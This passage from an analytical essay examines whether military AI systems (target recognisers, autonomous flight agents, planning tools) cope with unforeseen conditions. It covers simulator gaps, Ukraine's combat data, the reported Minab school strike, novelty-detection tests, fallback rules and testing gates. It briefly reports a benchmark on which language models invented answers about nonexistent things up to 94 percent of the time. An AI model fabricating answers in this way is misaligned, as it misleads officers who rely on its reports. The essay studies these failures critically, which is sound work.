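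The limit is hard to use in practice because calculating the distance requires knowing Q, which nobody knows before a war. The distance also counts differences that don't matter. If a new camera prints the date in the corner of every image, the two distributions have no images in common and the distance is 1. The limit then doesn't rule out any error rate, even though a good recogniser might ignore the date.

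Training on varied conditions can give protection that the distance between the training mixture and the real one does not measure. If a recogniser errs on at most 5 percent of images in each of three conditions (dry ground, snow and smoke), its error on any mixture of the three is also at most 5 percent, however far that mixture is from the one in training. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the proposal, but the guarantee does not cover other conditions, such as sandstorms.

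No guarantee can cover sandstorms without an assumption about how they relate to the training data. Suppose a certain kind of object never appears in training, and that every such object is a launcher in one possible war and a decoy in another. The training data are the same either way, so the recogniser gives the same answers in both wars. Each answer that is right in one war is wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1, and in at least one war it does no better than a coin toss. More data from the training distribution would not help, because they would fit both wars equally well.

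Engineers therefore assume some link between training and real engagements. They may assume, for example, that objects that look alike are alike, or that aircraft obey the same physics in the simulator and in the air. Premise 4 is one such assumption, and the evidence for it depends on what has changed between training and the engagement.

### The simulation gap

Small errors in a simulator can add up when an agent acts many times. Suppose that at every step, the simulator's distribution for what happens next is within a total variation distance of 0.001 of the real one. Over 1,000 steps, the distance between the distributions of simulated and real missions can reach 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63. Agents usually do better than this suggests, because they observe the results of their actions and can correct small deviations early.

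*One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) tested how much variety in training helps with this gap by flying racing drones with networks trained under different amounts of domain randomisation. Scores in real flight improved as randomisation fell from 30 percent to 10 percent, but with none, the drone no longer passed through the gates. Each network flew only three times, for 12 seconds, so the best value is uncertain. The results fit the idea that the variation in training should be wide enough to cover the real drone and not much wider.

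Randomisation covers only the settings that developers think to vary. The policy in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* at first received the time since the start of the engagement as an input, although this added nothing useful to its decisions. During real test flights, the controller ran continuously while a human operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off. The clock soon passed any value it had reached in training, and the policy behaved unpredictably. Varying the wind and the aircraft's properties could not have prevented this, because the problem came from how people ran the test.

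The best-known flight tests used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that software can fly it. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, in 12 flights against simulated opponents. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called it critical to fly the agents to check "the difference from the simulator to live flights". In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager said the team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The release does not describe these differences.

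In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks in practice dogfights with a crewed F-16, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. According to Defense News (2024), the two pilots on board the X-62A never had to take over, but officials declined to say how often the AI had won. They said the purpose was to show that such agents can be tested safely. The flights therefore provide good evidence about safe control but very little about fighting skill.

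The tests also don't show how well a policy would perform straight out of the simulator. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the first 21 flights. The tests support the weaker claim that a team can make an agent work in a real aircraft if they can fly it, correct it and fly it again within hours.

A later project on the same aircraft, Have Remy, tested transfer from simulation to flight more directly. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents to evade missiles and trained them in simple, randomised simulations. The best moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five flew in about half a dozen live flights in late 2025. James Wang, a flight test engineer, said the hope, as in Premise 4, was that the real world would fall within the variations the agents had met in training.

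Wang and two other participants judged that the agents had made the transition, and Lockheed Martin claimed "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points, as The Aviationist (2026) reports. These judgments come from people who worked on the project, and neither account gives figures comparing the agents' simulated and real performance. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose over, which left the crew floating in their seats. This may have been a sign of the simulation gap, or the agent may have done the same in the simulator. Repeating each flight in the simulator from the same starting conditions, as the drone racing experiment did, would show which.

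The missiles in Have Remy were simulated even when the aircraft was real. The flights therefore tested the simulator's model of the F-16, which engineers know very well, but not its model of an enemy missile, which they may know much less about. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes the X-62A more broadly for lacking real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. Lockheed Martin's intercepts in August 2026 used live sensor data, but a practice opponent, unlike a real enemy, doesn't try to kill anyone or keep its best equipment secret.

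Simulations of tactics and campaigns have much weaker support than simulations based on physics. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated. An air force can fire 50 missiles and compare their paths with a simulator's predictions, but it can't rerun a war to test a campaign model. If the model gives one side a 70 percent chance of winning and that side wins, the result is only weak evidence for that model over one that gave it 50 percent.

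Some of the uncertainty would remain even with a perfect model. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues compare predicting the enemy's next move to guessing an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors. So a good flight record for an agent that dodges missiles should not make anyone more confident in a planner trained on a campaign simulation.

### New sensors, new places and old records

A force can take its own system outside the training distribution by changing how or where it uses it. The Air Force recogniser failed after the sensor and viewing angle changed. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues similarly warn against using software tuned to one dialect of Arabic to assess social movements across the Middle East. These shifts are easier to prepare for than most because a force usually knows which sensor it will install or which country it will enter, so it can collect at least some new examples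 first.

Equipment that allies share with the enemy is a more dangerous case. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, and several NATO members have used them too. A recogniser trained only on images of a tank type in enemy hands may treat every tank of that type as hostile. It would then identify an ally's tank type correctly but wrongly label the tank hostile. More pictures of the tank would help only if the system also received information that distinguishes the two sides, such as markings or the positions of friendly units.

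Stale data are a separate problem, because sites can change after they are recorded. Suppose that 1 percent of the sites on a target list change their use each year. After seven years without a check, about 68 entries in a list of 1,000 are wrong. A recogniser may correctly identify a site in a seven-year-old photograph, but the site may have changed since. Further training cannot reveal such changes. The remedy is to record the age of each piece of evidence and require a new check when it is too old.

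### Adaptation in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how enemy behaviour can make a recogniser's training inadequate. Russian crews have covered some tanks with large metal shells, mainly to keep droutside explosives, such as those carried by drones, away from the tank. The shells also hide the turret and hull that a recogniser would use to identify it. Resilience Media reports that developers can now find these "turtle tanks", as well as camouflaged launchers for Lancet attack drones, in Ukraine's combat data. An enemy can defeat a recogniser without knowing anything about it, by reacting to the weapons it guides.

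Ukraine responds to this problem by collecting data continuously and letting others train on them. In January 2026 it set up the Dataroom, a secure environment built with Palantir where Ukrainian companies can train and validate their algorithms (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). In March it also offered allies access to combat data. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, spoke of millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*).

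In August, Britain became the first foreign partner in another Ukrainian platform, Avengers AI Labs. A month later, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British companies would be able to train models there without the data leaving the protected system. This eases two of the shortages described earlier, since the examples are real and secrecy no longer prevents sharing them.

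Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so five million frames contain far fewer than five million separate situations. If the frames come from tens of thousands of flights, the number of situations is probably closer to the number of flights. Annotators could also label only targets that somebody had found, so the most successful camouflage is probably missing from the annotations, as it is from logs of operators' corrections.

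Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on its battlefield data analyse over 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Even if the 70 percent figure is right, it is an average and doesn't show what happens in the weeks after Russian units change their appearance. Ukraine could measure this by keeping an unchanged copy of its recognition model each month and running it on all later footage alongside the newest version. The growing gap between their results would show how quickly enemy changes make the training outdated and how much of the lost accuracy retraining recovers.

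The data available to British companies resemble conditions in one possible war, against Russian equipment in Ukrainian terrain, as recorded by Ukrainian cameras. They would match fighting in a northern forest less closely, and fighting against another enemy less closely still.

### Can retraining keep up?

Supporters of the proposal can accept that the enemy will change and reply that developers will retrain the system in the field. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) quotes Fedorov as saying in March, "We must outperform Russia in every technological cycle." Whether this works depends on how fast the enemy changes and how fast developers can retrain the system.

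In a simplified model with invented figures, the enemy changes something every six weeks. Each change makes the current version of the system out of date, and the force needs four weeks to field a retrained one. The system is then out of date for the first four weeks of each cycle and current for the last two, a third of the time. If retraining takes eight weeks, each new version arrives two weeks after the enemy has moved on, and the system is never current. With a retraining time R and an interval C between changes, the share of time for which the system is current is

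1 − R/C if R is less than C, and 0 otherwise

The "never" depends on the enemy making changes at perfectly regular intervals. If changes come at random, even a slow force will sometimes have time to catch up, and the share becomes e^(−R/C). A cleverer enemy would wait until the system had recovered before making its next change. If that enemy needs one week to notice each update and respond, the share is 1/(R + 1), with R in weeks.

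| Share of time current, in percent | Retraining takes 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy changes every 6 weeks exactly | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Enemy changes at random, every 6 weeks on average | 72 | 51 | 26 |
| Enemy changes one week after each update | 33 | 20 | 11 |

R covers much more than computing. Somebody has to notice that the system is failing, gather and label new examples, retrain the system, check the result and install it on every device. The X-62A team could update its agents within hours, but its engineers watched every flight and pilots on board could take over. In a war, noticing the failure may be the slowest step, particularly if operators approve the errors.

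An out-of-date system is also rarely useless, since most of the enemy's equipment will look the same as before. Suppose a current version finds 90 percent of targets and an out-of-date one finds 60 percent. If the enemy changes its camouflage exactly every six weeks and retraining takes four, the system finds 70 percent on average. Cutting retraining to two weeks raises the average to 80. Training on many kinds of camouflage in advance could achieve the same if it lifted the out-of-date version from 60 to 75 percent. If retraining takes eight weeks, the system is always out of date, and advance training helps even more, raising the average from 60 to 75. Each method can therefore partly substitute for the other, and forces that update slowly have the most to gain from training on surprises.

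Fast updates can also weaken older skills, because training on the latest examples can cause the forgetting seen in the wildfire experiment. Suppose a system handles 50 kinds of situation and each update has an independent 1 percent chance of spoiling its performance in any one of them. The chance that an update spoils at least one is then about 40 percent. An extra week of checks would catch some of this damage, but it would also lengthen retraining from four weeks to five and halve the share of time for which the system is current, from a third to a sixth. In this model, that lowers the average from 70 to 65 percent. The extra week is worthwhile if an unchecked update would lower performance by more than five points on average, or if one of the spoiled skills is telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

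US policy currently favours speed. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose faults are unknown and then bypass it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the demand for rapid deployment and also called for reliable, controllable AI. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it did not specify which office would check for reliability and control, and it directed no money to the work. Their objection concerns replacement models from suppliers, but a hastily retrained recogniser raises the same problem.

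### The 2026 campaign against Iran

Operation Epic Fury was the largest known use of such systems in combat and should be the best test of Premise 4, but the public evidence is poor. Much of it comes from unnamed officials, and many outlets repeat a single Bloomberg investigation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

AI's large role in targeting is well established. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The language model's role is disputed. Kane and Chaudhry credit Claude with generating the roughly 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported in March that it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The disagreement may be partly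 over terms, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer approves it. Officials also said that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the same 24 hours, so some accounts may have confused the number struck with the number the model suggested.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In early July, the Associated Press (2026) wrote that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. In October,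 Pentagon officials intended to withhold their internal report until after the November elections at the earliest, and said the investigation was continuing.

Officials familiar with the inquiry largely agree on the basic error. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays Bloomberg's findings, walls and entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main database. Targeting staff reportedly used satellite pictures that were about seven years old.

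AI's contribution to the error is disputed. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports from the same investigation that Maven had helped cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and that nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in them, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

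CNN's sources put more blame on the commanders. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, but officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blame people.

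These accounts could all be partly true. Some staff may have trusted Maven to find old records while others dismissed alerts in a different program. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes clear that published reporting has not shown that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The reporting also has not shown that a recogniser misclassified a picture of the school.

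If the officials are right about the database, the failure came from a stale record rather than a brittle policy meeting unfamiliar conditions, and training on rare events would have done little to prevent it. The case is more relevant to operator feedback. The analyst's 2019 note was in effect a correction, made almost seven years before the strike, but it never reached the records that mattered. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how much it helps without figures for the stale records it misses, and staff who once expected Maven to catch such errors now have a better reason to rely on it.

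The reported successes rest on even less evidence. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told the Senate in May that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft". Seck (2026) explains in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that the tool converts top-secret intelligence about threats to a lower classification and delivers it to cockpits and drone crews in two or three seconds, instead of 20 to 30 minutes. The gain in speed is plausible and would matter to a pilot near a missile launcher. Conley said that his command had data to support the claim, but he did not say how many aircraft the tool had saved or how they were counted. Iranian fire had brought down two crewed US aircraft by then, but we cannot tell from that figure how many would have been lost without the tool.

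## Testing for surprises and falling back safely

To find out before a war whether training on surprises has worked, a military needs a controlled comparison that includes situations the system's developers have not seen.

Even a high score on a test drawn from the training scenarios cannot show how a system will handle unexpected events. In the wildfire experiment, two policies performed almost equally in a scenario both had trained on, but very differently on an island neither had seen.

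Withheld scenarios also become a less reliable test when developers reuse them to choose between versions of a system. Suppose developers build 20 versions, each of which would succeed 80 percent of the time in the long run, and test them all on the same 100 withheld scenarios. By luck alone, the best version will score about 87 percent. If the developers pick that version and report its score, they will overstate how good it is, so they need fresh scenarios for the final test.

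### A secret change partway through

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme evaluated agents by introducing a change without telling their developers what it would be or when it would begin. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* describes the procedure for Monopoly. An agent plays a series of games against three opponents that follow fixed rules. The first games use the normal rules. Partway through the series, for example in game 10 of 40, an outside team changes something, such as the number of dice or the colours of the streets. The change stays in force until the end of the series, and the agent may not stop to retrain.

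The agent must signal when it is confident that something has changed. The outside team records how often the agent wins before the change, after it, and towards the end of the series, when it has had time to adapt. They repeat each series because dice add luck. They draw the changes from a library of 45 to 50 and occasionally release a few used ones so that developers can learn from their failures.

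*NovPhy*, the physical-reasoning test bed, gives the programme's two standard measures of detection. The detection rate is

correctly detected trials / all trials

where a trial is one such series, and it counts as correctly detected only if the agent raises no alarm before the change and at least one after it. The delay is the number of changed tasks that the agent meets up to and including the one where it raises the alarm, averaged over the correctly detected trials.

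The first measure heavily penalizes agents that raise false alarms. If an agent has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm in each normal game, and 20 normal games come before the change, false alarms will spoil about a third of its trials. The second measure can make a poor detector look good. In *NovPhy*, which uses the game Angry Birds, the program with the shortest delay detected only 15 percent of the changes.

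### Results from games

In an independent SAIL-ON evaluation, the Monopoly agent from *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) beat the other teams' agents on most measures. The table gives its results for the changes the evaluators classed as hard.

| Change | Detected, in percent of trials | Games won, in percent |
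|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5 |
| New classes of object or action | 48 | 28.9 |
| New values, such as rents | 75 | 61.5 |
| New positions or colour groups | 32 | 81.6 |

A tester who measured only detection would have ranked the agents wrongly, because detecting more changes did not always mean winning more games. The agent missed most of the rearranged boards but won more often on them than on the normal one, presumably because its usual method of valuing properties still worked. It detected nearly half of the new classes but played badly. No rival detected more than 24 percent of those classes, yet one won 43 percent of its games.

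Other agents detected more. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) reports that an agent found 73.8 percent of an outside team's changes to Monopoly without a false alarm. In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023), evaluators who knew nothing about how the agent worked tested it on more than 60 changes in at least 600 series of 100 games. The agent missed 20 percent of the hard changes to relations between things but detected all the others, with no false alarms. Its win rate never fell by more than about 7 points.

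This agent stores the rules of Monopoly as explicit statements and uses them to predict what happens next. If a player with $500 pays the $50 fine to leave jail, the agent predicts a balance of $450. If the balance is $477 instead, it searches for a fine that explains the result, finds $23, and uses that figure in later planning. It missed only rule changes that its own play never revealed. One such change took effect only when the agent owned all the green streets, which are expensive, and in some series it never owned them all.

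These scores are evidence that secret changes make a workable test. They are much weaker evidence for training on surprises, because the most successful agents did not learn from a wide range of changed games. They used human-written rules, which they could correct one at a time. Two of the first three teams to go through the Monopoly evaluation did not use reinforcement learning.

Learned agents fared worse in *NovPhy*. The paper trained them on normal levels of Angry Birds, then changed something and told them when the change came. Averaged over eight kinds of change, a standard reinforcement learning agent passed 15 percent of the levels after the change. A version that kept learning during the trial passed 19 percent, and one with an added component for adapting to change passed 44 percent. Volunteers with little or no experience of the game passed 84 percent, after far fewer attempts.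 With gravity turned upside down or the slingshot on the other side of the screen, all three learned agents passed 1 percent or less.

The volunteers also detected 96 percent of the changes, usually on the first changed level. The best program detected 45 percent, but a program that shot at random, with a similar alarm attached, still detected 28 percent.

### A test of training on changes

None of these experiments compared agents that had trained on changes with agents that had not. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It studies language models that carry out computer tasks by typing commands. The paper's software analyzes a successful solution to find a condition it depends on, then changes that condition without telling the model. For example, if the solution saved a file in a certain folder, the software might make that folder read-only.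 It keeps a change only if the original solution now fails and a revised one succeeds, which shows that the task is still possible.

On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 97.0 percent of the time before the changes and 74.5 percent after them. The average for seven models fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent. Singh and colleagues then told the models what had changed, but not what to do about it, and calculated

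recovered share = (success when told − success when not told) / (success before the change − success when not told)

Suppose a planner succeeded in 90 percent of ordinary cases, 60 percent of changed ones, and 80 percent of changed ones when told about the change. Telling it would recover 20 of the 30 points lost, or two thirds. The other third would reflect difficulty coping with a known change. The seven models recovered a substantial share, so much of the problem lay in working out what had changed. Singh and colleagues found that agents often met evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause. Weaker agents tended to repeat what had already failed.

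Training agents on changed tasks raised their success on both ordinary tasks and changed tasks withheld from training. This result is more favorable to Premise 3, the claim that training on some surprises helps with others, than the Go experiments were. But the same software generated the training and test changes, so the two sets may be very similar. Also, no opponent searched for changes that the trained agents would handle badly.

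### Twenty simulated battles

Researchers have also used the SAIL-ON method in military simulators. In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2024) tested a planning agent called HYDRA. The work was led from a US Navy research centre and the institute SRI International. Aircraft had to destroy an enemy radar station and avoid a surface-to-air missile launcher. Each campaign had 20 battles, and something changed at a randomly chosen one. The baseline was the same planner without the ability to detect changes or revise its model. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the baseline result first and HYDRA's second.

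| Change | Targets destroyed before the change, in percent | Targets destroyed after it | Aircraft surviving after it | HYDRA's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles fly farther | 100 / 78 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 64 | 22 |
| Target is harder to destroy | 100 / 83 | 0 / 64 | 100 / 93 | 17 |
| Severe weather | 100 / 100 | 0 / 71 | 100 / 100 | 0 |

HYDRA helped most after the change. When the missiles' range grew, HYDRA seldom destroyed the target, but it prevented most of the losses. In another campaign, a site that the aircraft were not allowed to fire on appeared near the target. The baseline destroyed that site every time, while HYDRA destroyed it 5 percent of the time. HYDRA mostly avoided hitting the site by calling off the mission.

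In the test with longer-range missiles, HYDRA raised a false alarm in 22 percent of the normal battles that came before the change and destroyed the target in the other 78 percent. In the test with the tougher target, the figures were 17 and 83 percent. This pattern suggests that each false alarm caused the mission to fail. In a simpler simulator with less randomness, HYDRA raised no false alarms. Chao and colleagues say that HYDRA's model did not yet cover all the ordinary randomness of the detailed simulator, which would explain why it mistook random variation for a real change.

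The percentages are less certain than they look. Those in the first row are consistent with nine battles before the change and eleven after it, which together make exactly one campaign. If so, the 22 percent means two false alarms in nine battles, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 60 percent.

The test was also not fully withheld, because Chao and colleagues chose by hand which parts of its model HYDRA could revise. Their list included the things that changed in the test, which were missile ranges, the toughness of enemy equipment, zones of bad weather and protected sites near a target. The experiment therefore shows that a planner can work out which of several foreseen changes has happened, which is useful, but not that it can cope with unforeseen ones.

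HYDRA sometimes succeeded with a wrong diagnosis. When new enemy fighters shot down its aircraft, it could infer that the missiles' range had grown and send aircraft on a wider route. That route happened to avoid the fighters too, but it would stop working if they moved.

### What a clean record proves

Small samples are a general problem with tests of rare failures. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives, for large n,

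p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, testers can be 95 percent confident that a system's failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 if it completes 3,000 trials without a failure. If the rate were higher, a run that long without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. With one failure, testers need about 4,700 trials to make the same claim.

The 27 intercepts that Lockheed Martin reported from eight flights in August 2026 would support a much weaker claim. Even if all of them had succeeded and could be treated as independent, they would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 11 percent.

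The requirement that trials be independent is hard to meet. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each and the system responds to each scenario in much the same way every time, the 3,000 runs are closer to 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 10 percent.

The rule also covers only the kinds of situations sampled. Suppose 1 percent of real engagements are of a kind not included in the test, and the system fails in all of them. After 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate in the field could still be 1.1 percent, eleven times the 0.1 percent limit the test seemed to establish.

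### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Because no test can rule out surprises, a system needs some way of telling when it has met one. HYDRA's method is to compare what its plan predicted with what happened. In its general form, it calculates a score

C = Σ γ^i × distance(observed state i, expected state i)

with γ between 0 and 1, so that later states count for less, since small errors build up over a mission. In the military simulators, the timing of events varied so much that HYDRA compared only the final states. Each friendly aircraft that it expected to survive and lost added 10 to the score. If C exceeds a threshold T, HYDRA concludes that the world has changed and starts revising its model.

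The results depend on the value of T. In a hypothetical example, something important has changed in 20 of 1,000 battles. Scores average 4 in ordinary battles, with a standard deviation of 2, and 9 in changed battles, with a standard deviation of 3.

| Threshold | False alarms in 980 ordinary battles | Changes caught out of 20 | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 302 | 18 | 2 |
| 7 | 65 | 15 | 5 |
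| 9 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

If missing a change does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, 9 is the best of these thresholds. If it does 50 times as much, 7 is best, and if it does 200 times as much, 5 is best. So the threshold is a commander's decision as much as an engineer's. A commander who chooses 5 should know that about 94 percent of the alarms will be false, and that the crew may start to ignore alarms as a result.

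Another drawback of HYDRA's detector is that it works only after a battle, so it can prevent the second loss but not the first. People using a recogniser or a targeting program need a warning before they act on its output.

The easiest warning to build uses the system's own confidence. For instance, developers could send every answer with a confidence below 80 percent to an analyst. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-world recognition, explains that this is not enough because a learned system can assign high confidence to an unfamiliar input. Such a rule would probably have missed most of the Air Force recogniser's errors, because its confidence was far too high. Decoys are even harder to catch this way, because the enemy builds them to look familiar.

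Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading language models, when asked about things that do not exist, invented answers up to 94 percent of the time instead of saying that they did not know. Newer models may do better, but an officer who asks about a unit that the enemy has made up is asking the same kind of question.

### When falling back is dangerous

When a system detects something unfamiliar, it can decline to answer, switch to a simpler rule, or hand the decision to a person. Each of these is worth doing only if it leads to a better result than carrying on.

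A simple fallback rule can perform worse than the policy it replaces. On the unseen island in the wildfire experiment, the fixed rule beat the policy trained only on the easy scenario but lost to the one with mixed training, so switching to the rule would have improved results only for the first policy. Better training changes when a system should fall back, so developers have to test the fallback under the same withheld conditions as the policy.

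A system that hands cases over to people needs enough people to handle them. In the XVIII Airborne Corps, software lets 20 people do the targeting work of 2,000. If 10 percent of that work had to be done the old way, the corps would need about 200 people for that share. An enemy might also trigger handovers deliberately. If strange-looking objects reliably cause a recogniser to pass images to analysts, a few truckloads of them could give the analysts more than they can check, even if the recogniser misidentified none of the objects.

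Under missile attack, holding fire is itself a decision, and so is waiting for a person to look. Suppose an air defence system detects an object it cannot identify, which is either a missile or a friendly aircraft. Let p be the probability that it is a missile, M the harm if a missile gets through and A the harm of shooting down a friend. Firing causes less expected harm when

p > A / (A + M)

If a missile hit would be four times as bad as the loss of a friendly aircraft, the system should fire whenever p, the probability that the object is a missile, is above 20 percent. In a raid with as many missiles as friendly flights, an object that gives no other clue has a 50 percent chance of being a missile, so holding fire is more dangerous than firing. In the 2003 war, friendly flights vastly outnumbered missiles, and the chance would have been about 0.02 percent. Holding fire was much safer and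 would have saved the Tornado's crew.

A fallback that suits one of these situations can be fatal in the other, and the software may be unable to detect which one it is in. Commanders often know, so they can set the system in advance to hold fire by default when the sky is full of friendly aircraft and to engage by default during a raid. Choosing the fallback after the alarm leaves too little time; the Patriot crew had about a minute.

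The defence analyst Branko Ruzic makes a similar argument about whole units in Small Wars Journal. He wants commanders to know beforehand who may switch off a misbehaving system, how the unit returns to manual work, and how it preserves the records that investigators will need. He expects commanders without such plans either to do nothing or to switch off too much.

### What the rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires realistic tests, including against an adaptive adversary. As a fallback, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts certain supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles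 against sudden or massed attacks, where stopping to ask could be fatal.

The directive governs weapons, so it mostly does not cover planning and targeting software that leaves the decision to an officer. US forces have adopted such software faster than other military AI.

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, are looser and broader, covering military AI in general. Under them, each application should have a defined use and be tested within that use throughout its life, and people should be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The principles set no pass mark and leave enforcement to the member states. Neither they nor the American directive require tests with secret changes like those in SAIL-ON, and a test confined to the defined use would tend to omit such changes.

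The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, set a 30-day target for adopting new models and created a Barrier Removal Board. Kane and Chaudhry say the board can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than a statute, so if they are right, the board could in principle waive the directive's test requirements too. In May, the Pentagon increased the number of companies that may supply frontier models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry say it did not expand its capacity to evaluate the models accordingly.

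### Should a failed test stop a system?

Ruzic wants to bar targeting systems from leaving controlled trials until they pass stress tests involving many allies' vehicles, captured equipment, rare but serious cases, false or degraded sensor data, and broken communications. Red teams would attack each system with deception and corrupted training data, and could stop it from being fielded. At present, he writes, programme managers can read a red team's findings, declare an "acceptable risk" and field the system anyway.

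His best argument is the comparison with munitions. No manager would field a missile without live firings, because it is better to find a fault on a range than in combat. The case for testing is stronger for software in one respect, since every unit that runs the same model shares its faults.

People who fear delay can argue that keeping the old process also gets people killed. A pilot who waits for a slow threat warning is in danger while waiting, and if testing delays a faster tool by three months, pilots face that danger for three more months. The fair comparison is with the process that the new system would replace, which may never have been stress-tested itself. In a war like Ukraine's, the enemy may also have changed its methods by the time the tests are over.

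Ruzic replies that gates save time overall, because a friendly-fire disaster would halt operations for months. This holds only under certain conditions. Let d be the delay that the gate causes, q the chance that the system has a fault which would lead to such a disaster, c the chance that the gate catches it, and H the length of the halt. The gate saves time on average if

q × c × H > d

If a halt lasts 26 weeks and a gate catches half of such faults, a four-week delay saves more time than it takes only if q is above 31 percent. For a one-week delay, the threshold is about 8 percent. For most systems, the case for gates has to rest on the lives at stake, which is a stronger argument than speed.

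The length of the delay depends partly on staffing. Suppose a gate for a planning model consists of 3,000 withheld problems, and an experienced officer needs 20 minutes to judge each answer. The judging would take 1,000 hours, or four weeks for about six people. This fits within the Pentagon's 30 days if the problems and the officers are ready when the model comes out. Kane and Chaudhry take roughly this view. They call the removal of old barriers overdue, but object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. Tests that need real flights or captured equipment will take longer, regardless of staffing.

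A gate might reasonably be strict for software that can lead directly to a strike and light for software that schedules ammunition deliveries, where someone can reverse a mistake. Even a strict gate can miss weaknesses, since the best attackers in the Go experiments beat programs that earlier attackers had failed to break. A gate also depends on a workable fallback, because if a headquarters can no longer do its work without the software, its commander will be under great pressure to overrule a failed test.
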